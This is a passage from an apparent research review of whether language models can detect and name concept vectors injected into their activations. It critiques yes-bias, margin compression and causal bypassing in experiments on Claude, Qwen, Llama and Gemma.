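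The same paper warns that a very low false alarm rate can make d′ look high. This matters for Claude Opus 4.1, which had no false alarms in 100 control trials. If we treat its 20% success rate as a hit rate, d′ is about 1.0 if the true false alarm rate is 3%, and 2.2 if it is 0.1%. A hundred trials are too few to tell which rate is right.

There is a more serious problem, which extra control trials wouldn't solve. The formulas assume that the model applies the same threshold on both kinds of trial. That is reasonable when the signal is a faint tone, since a tone is unlikely to change how willing a listener is to say "yes". An injection might do exactly that. Suppose that the model's real sensitivity is d, that it says "yes" on control trials when the evidence exceeds k, and that an injection lowers this threshold by b. Then

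z(F) = −k

z(H) = d − k + b

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = d + b

The d′ formula counts the injection bias as sensitivity. A model with no ability to detect injections (d = 0), a threshold of 2.5 and an injection bias of 1.5 would have a false alarm rate of 0.6%, a hit rate of 16% and a d′ of 1.5, so it would look like a cautious model with a moderate ability to detect injections. The sham runs that Ferrara borrows from this tradition can't separate this bias from sensitivity either.

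To measure b, researchers need trials where the injection is present but the right answer is "no". They usually get them by keeping the injection and asking a control question about something else.

### How an equal push can look selective

Control questions can also mislead if the researcher only counts answers. Suppose that a model's yes-no margin is −6 for the introspection question and −14 for a control question such as "Is the Earth flat?" If nearly all the probability is on "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" at margin m is

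p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Now suppose that an injection raises both margins by 5.

| Question | Margin before | "Yes" before | Margin after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | −6 | 0.25% | −1 | 27% |
| Control | −14 | 0.00008% | −9 | 0.01% |

The injection shifted both margins by the same amount, but the model now answers "yes" to the injection question in about a quarter of trials and to the question of whether the Earth is flat in only about 1 in 8,000. Counting answers therefore hides the equal shift unless the two questions start from similar margins.

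The same goes for changes in probability. *Latent Introspection* reports that injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions whose answer is always "yes" or always "no", and takes this as confirmation that there is no general yes-bias. But a question that started at −14 logits could rise by nearly 8 logits and stay within that limit. The result is evidence against a general yes-bias only if the control questions started much closer to zero than −14.

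### Margins in smaller models

Several researchers have therefore compared the margins directly. In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet tested Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409, a 22-billion-parameter model, using a vector for text in capital letters. Godet made the vector by subtracting the activations for a normal greeting from those for the same greeting in capitals, then added it at the last token of the prompt. The prompt asked for a one-word answer to either "Do you detect an injected thought?" or "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

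Both margins started well below zero and rose together as the injection got stronger. At a strength of around 6, the model answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, much as in the example above. At higher strengths it could answer "yes" to both. The pattern across layers was also the same for both questions. Godet found the effect in smaller Qwen and Llama models too, the smallest of which had 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

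This shows that a single well-chosen strength can make a general effect look specific. It is less informative about Lindsey's experiment, because the injection here was applied to the token from which the model produces its answer, and the prompt didn't explain what an injected thought was.

A commenter on the post reran the comparison in Gemma 2 9B and 27B, with vectors made from single words and Lindsey's fuller prompt. The introspection and control margins moved more or less together for "water" but separated for "sandwich". In the 27B model at strength 2, a vector for "logic" moved the introspection margin to "yes" while the control margin stayed below its starting point, which an equal push toward "yes" on both questions can't explain. These are examples for individual words, so they don't show how often the two margins separate.

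In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a larger sweep on Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, injected a concept only on that sentence's tokens, and asked whether the model had detected it. Then they kept the injection but asked factual questions instead, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They tested 40 combinations of eight layers and five strengths from 1 to 5, with 10 concepts and 10 sentences for each combination.

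At layer 0 and strength 5, the model appeared to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy once the researchers had adjusted for its usual preference for "no". But the injection had raised the margin by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. The shifts matched at every layer, as these averages over the five strengths show:

| Injected layer | Shift on the detection question | Shift on factual questions |
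|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across the 40 cells, but the correlation would be just as high if the shift on the detection question were always two logits larger. The average difference between the shifts is stronger evidence, and it was close to zero. Hahami and colleagues report it as −0.006 ± 0.033 logits in their paper on introspection fine-tuning. Their figure apparently comes from the same sweep, so the two papers are best counted as one result.

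The 97.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model still leaned toward "no" on average. Its margin without an injection was −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 brings it to −0.77, which corresponds to a probability of about 32% for "yes".

Hahami and colleagues conclude that injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Their figures support this only for the two earliest layers. From layer 8 onward, injection made "yes" slightly less likely on both questions. The sweep is also a weak test of late layers, because vectors of a fixed length are small relative to the activations there.

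Agreement to within a few hundredths of a logit is surprising for questions worded so differently, and the measurement would be worth repeating. The agreement is also between averages over ten concepts, which could hide some concepts that the model detects and others that mainly disturb its factual answers. And the model could often identify which of ten sentences had received an injection, so the injection did leave information it could use.

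### A push toward "yes" or toward uncertainty

Injection could raise the margin on a "no" question without favouring "yes". If it makes the model less certain of everything, margins far below zero will rise and margins far above zero will fall. Godet suggests this explanation, and Sridharan develops it in *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

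Sridharan used Lindsey's explanation of the experiment, 50 concepts, seven layers per model and strengths from 3.5 to 6, and computed

introspection score = shift on the detection question − shift on factual questions

The average over all models was 0.013 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. On this measure, injection did not generally move the detection question further than the factual ones.

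The scores varied widely between models, though. The score was +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and +3.27 in a Llama model with 3 billion, but −2.83 in a Qwen model with 32 billion and −2.79 in an OLMo model with 7 billion. One model could introspect even if others do not, so an average of zero across models is weak evidence about any of them. The shifts on the two questions also correlated strongly in many models but less so in several others, including the largest Qwen.

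Sridharan found that the more strongly an individual question's margin favoured "no" before the injection, the more the injection raised that margin. This fits the toy model of injection as dilution, in which a large added vector leaves later layers with less information about the question, so the answers to different questions should become more alike.

Such compression distorts the introspection score. Suppose that an injection halves every margin. The introspection question goes from −6 to −3, a shift of +3, and the control question goes from −14 to −7, a shift of +7. The score is the first shift minus the second, so it would be −4 even if the model detected nothing. If the model did detect the injection, and this added 4 logits to its answer, the score would be zero and the detection would go unnoticed. Conversely, a model with no self-knowledge could get a positive score if the control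 question started closer to zero than the introspection question. The subtraction removes a push that affects both questions equally, but it removes compression only when their starting margins are similar.

To separate compression from a yes-bias, Sridharan reversed the questions. The factual questions now had the answer "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A yes-bias should raise the margins on the new factual questions, while compression should lower them. A model that detects the injection should move toward "no" on the new detection question, and should move further than it does on the factual ones.

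| Model | Inverted detection question | Inverted factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 235B | Toward "no" | Toward "no" |
| Qwen 14B | Toward "yes" | Toward "no" |
| Gemma 1B | Toward "yes" | Toward "yes" |
| Mistral 123B | Toward "no" | Toward "yes" |

Injection made Qwen 235B and Qwen 14B less likely to affirm obvious facts, which counts against a simple yes-bias. Gemma 1B does appear to have a yes-bias. Sridharan treats Mistral 123B as one of the irregular cases, but its pattern is what we would expect from a model that detects injections. At the level of individual questions, the starting margin still predicted most of the shift in both versions of the experiment.

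However, compression can't account for every "yes". A margin that shrinks toward zero gives at most a 50% chance of "yes", but Gemma detected some concepts in at least 90% of trials, which would take a margin of at least about +2.2. Something else must have raised the margin above zero in those trials, whether detection or a push toward "yes" that some vectors happen to have.

In the comments on the post, a *Latent Introspection* researcher objected that Sridharan had left the vector on throughout the question and the answer. They argued that this adds a lot of noise to the logits, and that removing the vector before the question largely avoids it. Noise later in the reply can't affect the margin, which comes from the first token of the answer. But the criticism still applies, because the vector was active during the question and the last token of the prompt. It also applies to Lindsey's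 main experiment.

### Unrelated questions in larger models

The best evidence against a simple yes-bias comes from the largest models. Injection might favour affirmative answers or reduce the model's confidence, so Lindsey used unrelated questions to test both possibilities. Injection didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to these questions more often. However, Lindsey counted answers and didn't report how strongly the model preferred "no" to "yes". Injection could have pushed the model equally toward "yes" on every question without changing its answers to the unrelated ones, if the model was much more confident that Australia is smaller than Asia than that nobody had injected a thought.

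Another of Lindsey's prompts gives a rough idea of how large such a push might be. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and in 42% with one at strength 2. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. The two rates correspond to margins of −1.4 and −0.3, so the margin was about 1.1 higher with the injection.

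A push of that size is too small to explain Lindsey's main result. Even if the true false positive rate were 3%, about the highest rate consistent with no false positives in 100 control trials, the push would raise the rate of "yes" to only 8%. Compression explains the result better, since shrinking every margin to 23% of its original size, as the injection did here, would raise a 3% rate to about 31%. But a control question with an original margin of −14 would then get a "yes" about 4% of the time, and Lindsey saw no such increase. These estimates are crude because Opus 4.1 wrote free answers and its real margins are unknown. They suggest that neither account fits both of his results unless the control questions happened to start at suitable margins.

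Lindsey also tested whether the model says "yes" because the injected vector makes it more likely to mention the concept, and claiming a detection is the easiest way to do so. He changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected concept either way. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the control with 20 questions in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They picked the ten concepts that each model detected most often and injected them at 15 layers and five strengths, from 3.5 to 6 in Qwen and from 7 to 11 in Llama. This gave 750 trials per question in each model.

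| What the question asks | Answer without injection (Qwen / Llama) | Qwen "yes" with injection | Llama "yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model remembers earlier conversations | Yes / No | 54.0% | 0.1% |
| Whether a household fire can destroy a diamond | Yes / Yes | 51.5% | 30.1% |
| Whether the model is especially interested in fruit | No / No | 22.7% | 0.7% |
| Whether snakes have eyelids | No / No | 2.9% | 11.2% |
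| Whether the model can smell or hear | No / No | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The other 15 questions | No / No | 0 to 1.5% | 0 to 0.4% |

Injection rarely turned a "no" into a "yes". The fruit question was an exception, though Qwen also tends to guess "apple" when it misidentifies the injected concept. A bias toward "yes" should not have changed the answers to questions the models already answered "yes" without injection, but under injection they said "yes" to these only about 30 to 54% of the time. Compression would explain this, as would answers too garbled to count.

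These rates are averages over 75 combinations of layer and strength, including many that produce few detections. If a model said "yes" to everything in five of those combinations and never in the others, its average would be only 6.7%. The table therefore rules out a yes-bias across most combinations, but not one confined to a few.

Lederman and Mahowald also examined the margin between "yes" and "no" using the logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's activations through the model's final conversion into token scores, skipping the remaining layers. They applied it to trials in which the model coherently denied an injection. In the layers after the injection, "yes" was far more probable relative to "no" than on control trials, but the last layers suppressed it. On the unrelated questions, injection mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its usual value.

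This comparison is appropriate because it would reveal a push too small to change the answer, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the main text, the ratio often rose 10 to 1,000 times in middle layers, or 2 to 7 logits. An appendix gives 10⁶ to 10¹² times, or 14 to 28 logits, for what seems to be the same comparison. The direction is the same in both, and the contrast with the control questions doesn't depend on which is right. But an intermediate layer's scores are not the model's answer, and the experiment doesn't show how much the final margins differed between the two kinds of question.

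### Questions that resemble the detection question

A model might say "yes" only to questions set up like the one about injected thoughts. In that prompt, the model reads that a researcher can alter it and will do so in half the trials, so "yes" is a reasonable guess. An unrelated question about snakes lacks this setup. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote control questions that kept the setup but asked about something else.

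Some of these questions concerned experiences that a language model can't have. In one, the researcher claimed to be able to give the model the sensation of having hands, said this would happen on half the trials, and asked whether the model could feel them. Other versions were about seeing images, touching things or seeing the user's face. The most absurd question was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

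With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials. It affirmed that Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent answers, and never did so without an injection. So there is a substantial yes-bias for questions in this format, which did not show up with the unrelated questions. Qwen still answered "yes" most often when asked about injected thoughts. At layer 30, it claimed to detect an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent answers, averaged over strengths.

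Lederman and Mahowald take the gap as support for real introspection, and take the general susceptibility to "yes" to depend on how plausible the claim is. But an equal shift toward "yes" on all three questions would produce the same ranking. The three rates correspond to margins of about +0.2 logits for injected thoughts, −0.9 for hands and −1.6 for the cow. If the model's initial margin for "yes" was 1.1 logits lower for hands than for injected thoughts, and 1.8 lower for the cow, the same shift would account for all three rates. Differences of that size seem quite likely for claims so unequal in plausibility. This calculation ignores differences between concepts, but it shows that the margins need to be compared before the gap can provide much evidence of introspection.

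An even closer comparison is to ask about injected thoughts in another model. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen or Llama, showed the model a transcript of the usual conversation with a different AI, and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that AI. The transcript gives no evidence either way. At many layers, the models reported an injection in the other AI about as often as they had reported one in themselves, and at some strengths more often. Reports at those layers are therefore poor evidence of self-knowledge, even if they separate injection trials from control trials well.

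At some early layers the first-person rate was much higher. In Qwen this was clearest at layers 20 to 35 with strengths 5 and 6, the range used for several of the paper's later experiments. An earlier version of the paper interpreted the gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state.

Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about another AI contained a whole transcript, so it was much longer than the original. When they wrote equally long prompts that presented the transcript as the model's own conversation, Qwen's detection rate at early layers fell to about the level for another AI, even when they asked the model to answer from its current internals. The gap was mostly due to the form of the prompt, not whose state the question was about.

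They then tried a shorter prompt in which a researcher addresses two AIs, Qwen and "Chat", and asks Qwen whether it detects a thought in Chat. Qwen said "yes" far more often than with the long prompt, though often still significantly less than when asked about itself. Some first-person advantage therefore remains at strength 6, the only strength they report for this test. But the unfamiliar speaker role in this format might have affected the answers, and they are now more cautious about claiming direct access. They still consider the detection effect robust at the layers where it exceeds all their controls.

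That conclusion is reasonable for detection as a behaviour, but the revision weakens the case for those layers. The researchers chose them partly because reports about another AI were rare there. If the prompt's length made those reports rare, their low rate doesn't show that the layers are free of yes-bias. Most of the evidence would then have to come from the short questions about hands and the cow, whose starting margins are unknown.

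A better control question would be about as long as the detection question, use the same setup and have a similar margin before injection. Researchers could then inject the same concepts at the same layers and strengths and compare the shifts. They could include some questions whose right answer is "yes" to detect compression. The closest controls so far are a set of questions in *Latent Introspection* that have clear answers but that the model often gets wrong. Those errors suggest that many of these questions have initial margins closer to zero than questions about obvious facts do.

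On the confusing questions, injection changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 on the introspection question. In several conditions, the change was larger on the confusing questions. Random noise of the same length as the concept vector had almost no effect on the probability of "yes", so disturbance alone doesn't explain the shift. But a concept vector evidently also sways answers unrelated to the model's own state, at least when the model is unsure of them.

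## Whether naming the concept shows self-knowledge

A bias toward answering "yes" can explain why a model claims to detect an injection, but not why it then names the right concept out of thousands of possible words. Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model names the concept, which seems to exclude answers that come from this bias alone.

A model can name the concept correctly without self-knowledge, because the injected vector can supply the name. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in almost anything the model writes, so a model that says "yes" for any reason will tend to follow it with the right word. This should happen more often as the injection gets stronger.

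### How a push produces the right word

Part of the injected vector travels through the residual stream to the point where the model scores each word. If u is the direction the model uses to score "bread", and we ignore normalisation and everything the later layers do, the injection raises that word's logit by

α(v · u)

Suppose that a model has just written "The thought is about". It has to continue with something, and without an injection "bread" has a probability of 0.01%. If the direct push is 2.5 logits per unit of strength, the probability rises like this:

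| Strength α | Probability of "bread" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% |

This imaginary model can't detect anything, yet it goes from almost never naming the concept at an injection strength of 2 to usually naming it at 4.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives a real example from two Mamba-type models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, which carry information from token to token in a running state. The researchers wrote the models' answer, including the claim of detection, and left only the concept word blank. With "lightning" injected at eight times the average activation length, both models ranked that word first. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in one model and 25,338th in the other. Across all concepts tested, Mamba-3 ranked the right word first in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron in 93 of 99. The paper doesn't treat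 this as evidence that the models noticed anything, since they had no chance to say "no".

Gemma could also name the injected concept in many trials where it would otherwise have denied an injection. When Macar and colleagues wrote the "yes" into its answer, the model named the right concept in 57.7% of trials, although it claimed a detection in only 39.5% when it answered freely. Resetting the gates, the features that support Gemma's default "no", cut detection to 10.1% but cut correct naming after a written-in "yes" only to 46.2%.

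Gemma detected injections best when they were made in the middle layers, while its forced identification kept improving as injections moved toward the last layers. This is what we would expect if the name comes largely from the injection pushing the output toward the concept, because a late injection passes through fewer layers before reaching the output. But the two abilities aren't completely separate, since for injections in the middle-to-late layers, the concepts Gemma detected more often were also the ones it named more often.

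### Causal bypassing

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), Morris and Plunkett describe a general form of this problem, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention on an internal state might change the model's report by a route that doesn't pass through that state.

One of their examples involves training a model to take risks and then asking it about its attitude to risk. The training might create a preference for risk and, separately, store the sentence "I am risk-seeking" as a fact. The model's report would then be accurate, but it would stay the same even if the preference disappeared. In the injection experiment, the vector for bread might make the model talk about bread without making it aware of any effect on its own state.

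Detecting an injection seems to be stronger evidence of self-knowledge than naming the concept. Morris and Plunkett saw no plausible way for a bread vector to make a model claim detection except through the model's altered state, whereas the vector has an obvious way to make the model say "bread" directly. Lindsey likewise finds the correct name unsurprising once the model has noticed the injection.

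Morris and Plunkett disagree with Lindsey about what a bypassed name lacks. They say it fails Lindsey's criterion of grounding. But the name does depend on the injected state, since a different vector would have produced a different word. On Lindsey's account, it would look more like his example of the model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love", which fails only because the model registered nothing about itself beforehand. What the name lacks depends on whether the "state" is just an active concept or the model's thinking about that concept. On either view, a correct name adds little evidence of self-knowledge.

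Bypassing may also affect detection. In the comments on the post, Derek Shiller asks readers to imagine a playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes and describe an aardvark. The playwright includes the "yes" so that the aardvark will fit, so it is no evidence of what the playwright is experiencing. An injection might similarly incline the model toward a reply that the concept fits into. Morris and Plunkett have since added a note to their post conceding that detection might not avoid the problem.

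A model could claim to detect an injected concept, such as bread, because the claim lets it mention the concept. The usual controls for yes-bias would miss this. Saying "yes" when asked whether snakes have eyelids doesn't make it easier to mention bread, so the model could still answer every control question correctly.

Shiller's objection led Lindsey to try the prompt that invites the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detects nothing. Opus 4.1 succeeded in nine of 50 trials (18%) with that prompt, which counts against the aardvark explanation. But the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 31%, so it could be half the original 20%.

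Macar and colleagues repeated this variant in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, and added one with instructions that reward the model for detecting an injection but penalise it for mentioning any concept. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives. The penalty is a limited control, because a written instruction doesn't remove the injection's push toward the concept word.

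A proposal in the same discussion would make the injection push the model away from a false "yes". The researcher tells the model that some trials contain an injected thought about one concept, such as trumpets, then injects bread and asks whether it detects an injected thought. If the injection only makes the model more likely to mention bread, "no" should now be the easier way to begin an answer that mentions it.

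### What models guess when they are wrong

Lederman and Mahowald examined what models say when an injection may be too weak to supply the concept's name. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Both models claimed to detect an injection much more often than they named the right concept. Across layers, Qwen's highest rates were 53.9% for detection and 13.9% for correct identification. Llama's were 31.7% and 12.9%.

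One proposal is that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the model registers that something is unusual but has no access to what it is. On this view, the model names the concept correctly because the injection steers its output, and wrong names should reflect what it tends to say by default. Singh and colleagues distinguish this proposal from their own criticism, in which they accept that models detect injections and ask what kind of process detection is.

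Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". The second most common, "dog", made up 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Lindsey found that when the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 reported an injected concept in trials without one, it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

Part of the explanation may be that Qwen treats "apple" as a typical word. It gives "apple" a probability of 97% when prompted with "Name a word", but only 2.4% with "Pick a random word". With the introspection prompt and no injection, the probability stayed below 0.02% at every layer, so the introspection prompt alone doesn't elicit the word. Llama's results are harder to explain, since it gives "apple" a probability of just 0.01% when asked to name a word.

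After Lederman and Mahowald removed the apple guesses, Qwen's other wrong guesses were still somewhat more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. The researchers take all this to mean that the guesses don't depend on what was injected.

The scoring makes that conclusion too easy to reach. The grader was told to be very lenient and to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "cold" for snow or "hamburger" for food. Near misses therefore counted as correct, which partly explains why the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept.

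The frequency of "apple" among the wrong guesses is better evidence, because no grading rule explains it. If Qwen had a vague impression of each concept, even its unrelated guesses should vary with the concept to some extent. But at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, "apple" made up more than 85% of wrong guesses. Qwen's reports about itself also most exceeded its reports about another AI at these settings, so detection looked most like self-knowledge where wrong guesses revealed almost nothing about the injected concept.

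### Giving the model the word

To test whether detection and identification can change independently, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." They then ran the trial as usual. The largest improvements were:

| Model and measure | Layer | After "Ok." | After the concept word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, detection | 75 | 22.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen, correct identification | 35 | 6.1% | 23.8% |
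| Llama, detection | 40 | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama, correct identification | 40 | 8.1% | 17.4% |

Identification improved by more percentage points than detection at every layer in both models. This is good evidence that the two can vary separately, though the result is to be expected because the prompt now contains the answer. A model that answers "yes" can name the concept by copying a stray "Bread." from earlier in the conversation. It doesn't follow that the model uses the same strategy when the word isn't in the prompt.

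The control trials are more informative than the improvement. Neither model ever claimed a detection when it had apparently said "Bread." but had received no injection, so their claims can't rest only on noticing an odd word in their earlier output. This supports the view that the models detect something internal. But the same experiment weakens the case that they identify the concept through introspection, because they readily take its name from the text when they can.

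### Stopping the injection before the answer

If the injected vector supplies the concept's name while the model is writing, the model should name the concept correctly less often when the injection stops before the answer begins. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in Qwen by removing the vector at the end of the user's turn. They searched the answers for the exact concept word instead of using their grader, which they considered too permissive for this purpose.

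Detection hardly changed when the injection stopped before the answer, but mentions of the concept fell sharply at layers 50 to 90. At some layers the difference in detection was not significant, and at most of the others detection was slightly higher when the injection continued. The model can therefore claim to detect an injection without a vector acting on its answer as it writes, which rules out the simplest kind of direct push toward "yes". It often does need the vector at that stage to name the concept, at least for injections in later layers.

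But at layers 20 to 40, removing the vector while Qwen wrote its answer made no significant difference to how often it mentioned the concept. The vector's direct effect during writing therefore can't be the main source of the word. Qwen must have got it from the prompt's stored activations, which still carry the effects of the injection. So the model may be retrieving something about the concept, and these are the layers where the case for self-knowledge in Qwen seemed best.

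### Why the right name comes late

Lederman and Mahowald also measured how far into a response the model names a concept. They injected concepts at layers 20 to 35 with strengths 5 and 6, and ran every trial five times. "Apple" and other wrong names appeared about 12 words into the response. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. When a grader read the responses one word at a time, the detection claim was usually clear first, often from the first token. Wrong names came next and correct ones last.

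In their interpretation, Qwen outputs a default word unless steering is strong enough to override it, and overriding it takes time. This fits poorly with the previous experiment, where Qwen mentioned the concept about as often at these layers without steering during the answer as with it. The effect of steering therefore doesn't seem to need to build up as Qwen writes.

The delay could have a more ordinary cause. A model that describes an impression before naming it will reach the name later than one that simply answers "apple". In one of Lindsey's successful trials, where the concept was "poetry", Opus 4.1 first described something arriving from outside, like a whisper, and then suggested language or perhaps poetry.

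The problem with such an answer is that by the fortieth word, the text may contain several hints about the concept, which the model can read. The "amphitheaters" answer, in which the model noticed only after using the word, is the extreme case. Lindsey found that this happened especially when the concept was injected in later layers. Injection in very late layers also sometimes made the model mention the concept without ever recognising an injection.

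Lindsey's grading rule about order allows an answer that begins with "yes", continues with 40 words about waves and salt, and concludes that the thought must be about the ocean. The model might have detected the thought internally but could have inferred its subject from the words it had already written, as any reader might.

To measure how much the earlier words in an answer hint at the concept, researchers could cut each successful answer just before the concept word and have a copy of the model without the injection complete it. If the copy gave the right name nearly as often as the injected model, the name would be poor evidence of access to an internal state. Requiring a one-word answer would remove these hints, but the injection would still directly make the concept word more likely.

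### Asking after the injection has ended

The main opposing evidence comes from *Latent Introspection*. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed the first user message and a scripted reply, then removed the vector before asking about it.

The injection can still have an effect because a transformer doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. Its KV cache stores the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens. The first turn is word for word the same in every trial, so the transcript contains no hint of the concept.

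The detection rate of 39.9% in this experiment depended on the explanatory document, which also contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. But the same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, because the model then claimed an injection on 97% of control trials.

To test identification, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and gave the model a numbered list of them, plus an option for no injection. The model had to answer with a number, and the researchers shuffled the list between trials. They measured how much the answers revealed about the injected concept using mutual information:

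I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

The mutual information I is how much the model's answer reduces the uncertainty H about which concept was injected. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I would be zero if the answers didn't depend on the injected concept, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if each of the nine concepts always got its own answer. The plain prompt gave 0.61 bits, and the explanatory document raised this to 1.05. The highest value under any of 24 prompts was 1.66 bits.

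These figures are clearly above zero, but mutual information doesn't require the answers to be correct. A model that always answered "truth" for love and "love" for truth would score as well on those two concepts as one that got both right. The results for each concept, with the explanatory document, are easier to interpret:

| Concept | Share of answers when injected | Average share over all nine injections |
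|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Average accuracy is about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Nearly three quarters of it comes from programming and truth, which are also the model's default answers, much as "apple" is in the larger Qwen. The model chose "death" less often when death was the injected concept than it did on average. Love and fear may be the most convincing cases, because the model rarely gave those answers when those concepts weren't injected.

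The percentages come from a logit lens reading at layer 62 of 64, not from the model's final output, and the signal drops in the last two layers. The calculation also leaves out the "no injection" option, so it resembles forced identification, where the researcher takes the injection as given and the model only has to name the concept.

Across the 24 prompts, detection and identification tended to improve together in the main model, with a correlation of 0.68. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign that both may draw on a common ability. In two larger models the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Even in the main model, detection was no better than chance on the prompt with the highest mutual information.

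### Does a persisting concept count as a recognised one?

In a comment on *Introspection or entropy?*, the *Latent Introspection* researchers called identifying the concept without active steering a major source of evidence for introspection. A yes-bias can't explain correct identification, since saying "yes" more readily doesn't help a model choose between concepts such as love and fear.

Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment shows only that the effects of steering persist. The altered keys and values may keep influencing the model after the vector is removed, without the model recognising that influence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit in the latest version of their paper. They now describe the result as concept-specific intervention reporting, in which later processing uses the persisting concept to produce an answer, and they don't claim that the model monitors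 its own states.

The reply is right, but the experiment still rules out the simplest form of the artefact. A push toward the word "fear" doesn't favour the digit 4, and the number next to "fear" changes from trial to trial. The model has to match something left over from the first turn to an item on the list, then give that item's number.

Language models routinely match the topic of earlier text to an item on a list. If the first message had been about fear, attention could link that topic to "fear" on the list, and we would call this reading. An injected concept might make the model treat the earlier text as though it had been about fear. The answer would then depend on an internal state, without help from the transcript, so it would meet Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality. The result doesn't require the model to represent the concept as its own thought, or as something a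 researcher had injected.

A researcher could test whether the answer depends on being asked about an injection by keeping the altered cache and the shuffled list but asking the model to pick any number. If the model chose the injected concept's number just as often, the injection's persisting effect would be enough to explain the result.

*Did I See It or Think It?* makes a comparison of this kind in models that take images as well as text. Gemma 3 27B named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3% when given the same injection and a prompt that didn't ask about thoughts. Because the injection was the same in both conditions, this is the best evidence so far that a correct name can reflect more than the injection making that word more likely. Some of the gap may still come from the wording, since an out-of-place word is a natural answer to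 a question about a strange thought.

Among the models that followed the comparison prompt, only Gemma showed this advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B claimed a detection on 61% of concept injections, compared with 9% for random vectors and none without an injection, but it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials. With steering alone, it produced the word in 8.7%. Asking the model about its thoughts made it less likely to say the injected word, so its few correct names are not evidence of self-knowledge, even though its detections were selective. The rate under steering alone should also rise with injection strength, so the comparison is fair only when both prompts use the same layer and strength.

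## Tests that hold strength fixed and vary the right answer

An injection can produce both a correct "yes" and a correct name by pushing on the model's output. To control for this, researchers can inject something in every trial, at the same strength, and change only which answer is right. If they inject "bread" into one of ten sentences and ask which sentence it was, a push toward "yes" or toward the word "bread" doesn't help the model answer.

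The chance level in such a test doesn't depend on the model's biases. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model names sentence i. If its answer doesn't depend on where the injection is, its average accuracy over the ten positions is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10 = 1/10

because the probabilities add up to 1. A model that always says "3" scores 10%, and so does one whose answers have become random. Too strong an injection can still lower the score of a model that would otherwise succeed, but damage alone can't raise the score above 10%.

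### Locating the injected sentence

Hahami and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, the same model in which injection had shifted the yes-no margin equally for the detection question and factual questions. They gave the model ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and injected a concept only on the tokens of one sentence. They repeated the trial until each sentence had received the injection once.

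The researchers also wrote the start of the model's answer, which said that it detected an injected thought and broke off just before the sentence number. They counted the number from 1 to 10 with the highest logit as the model's choice. As in forced identification, the model couldn't deny the injection, so the test shows whether it can locate an injection once the researcher has said there is one.

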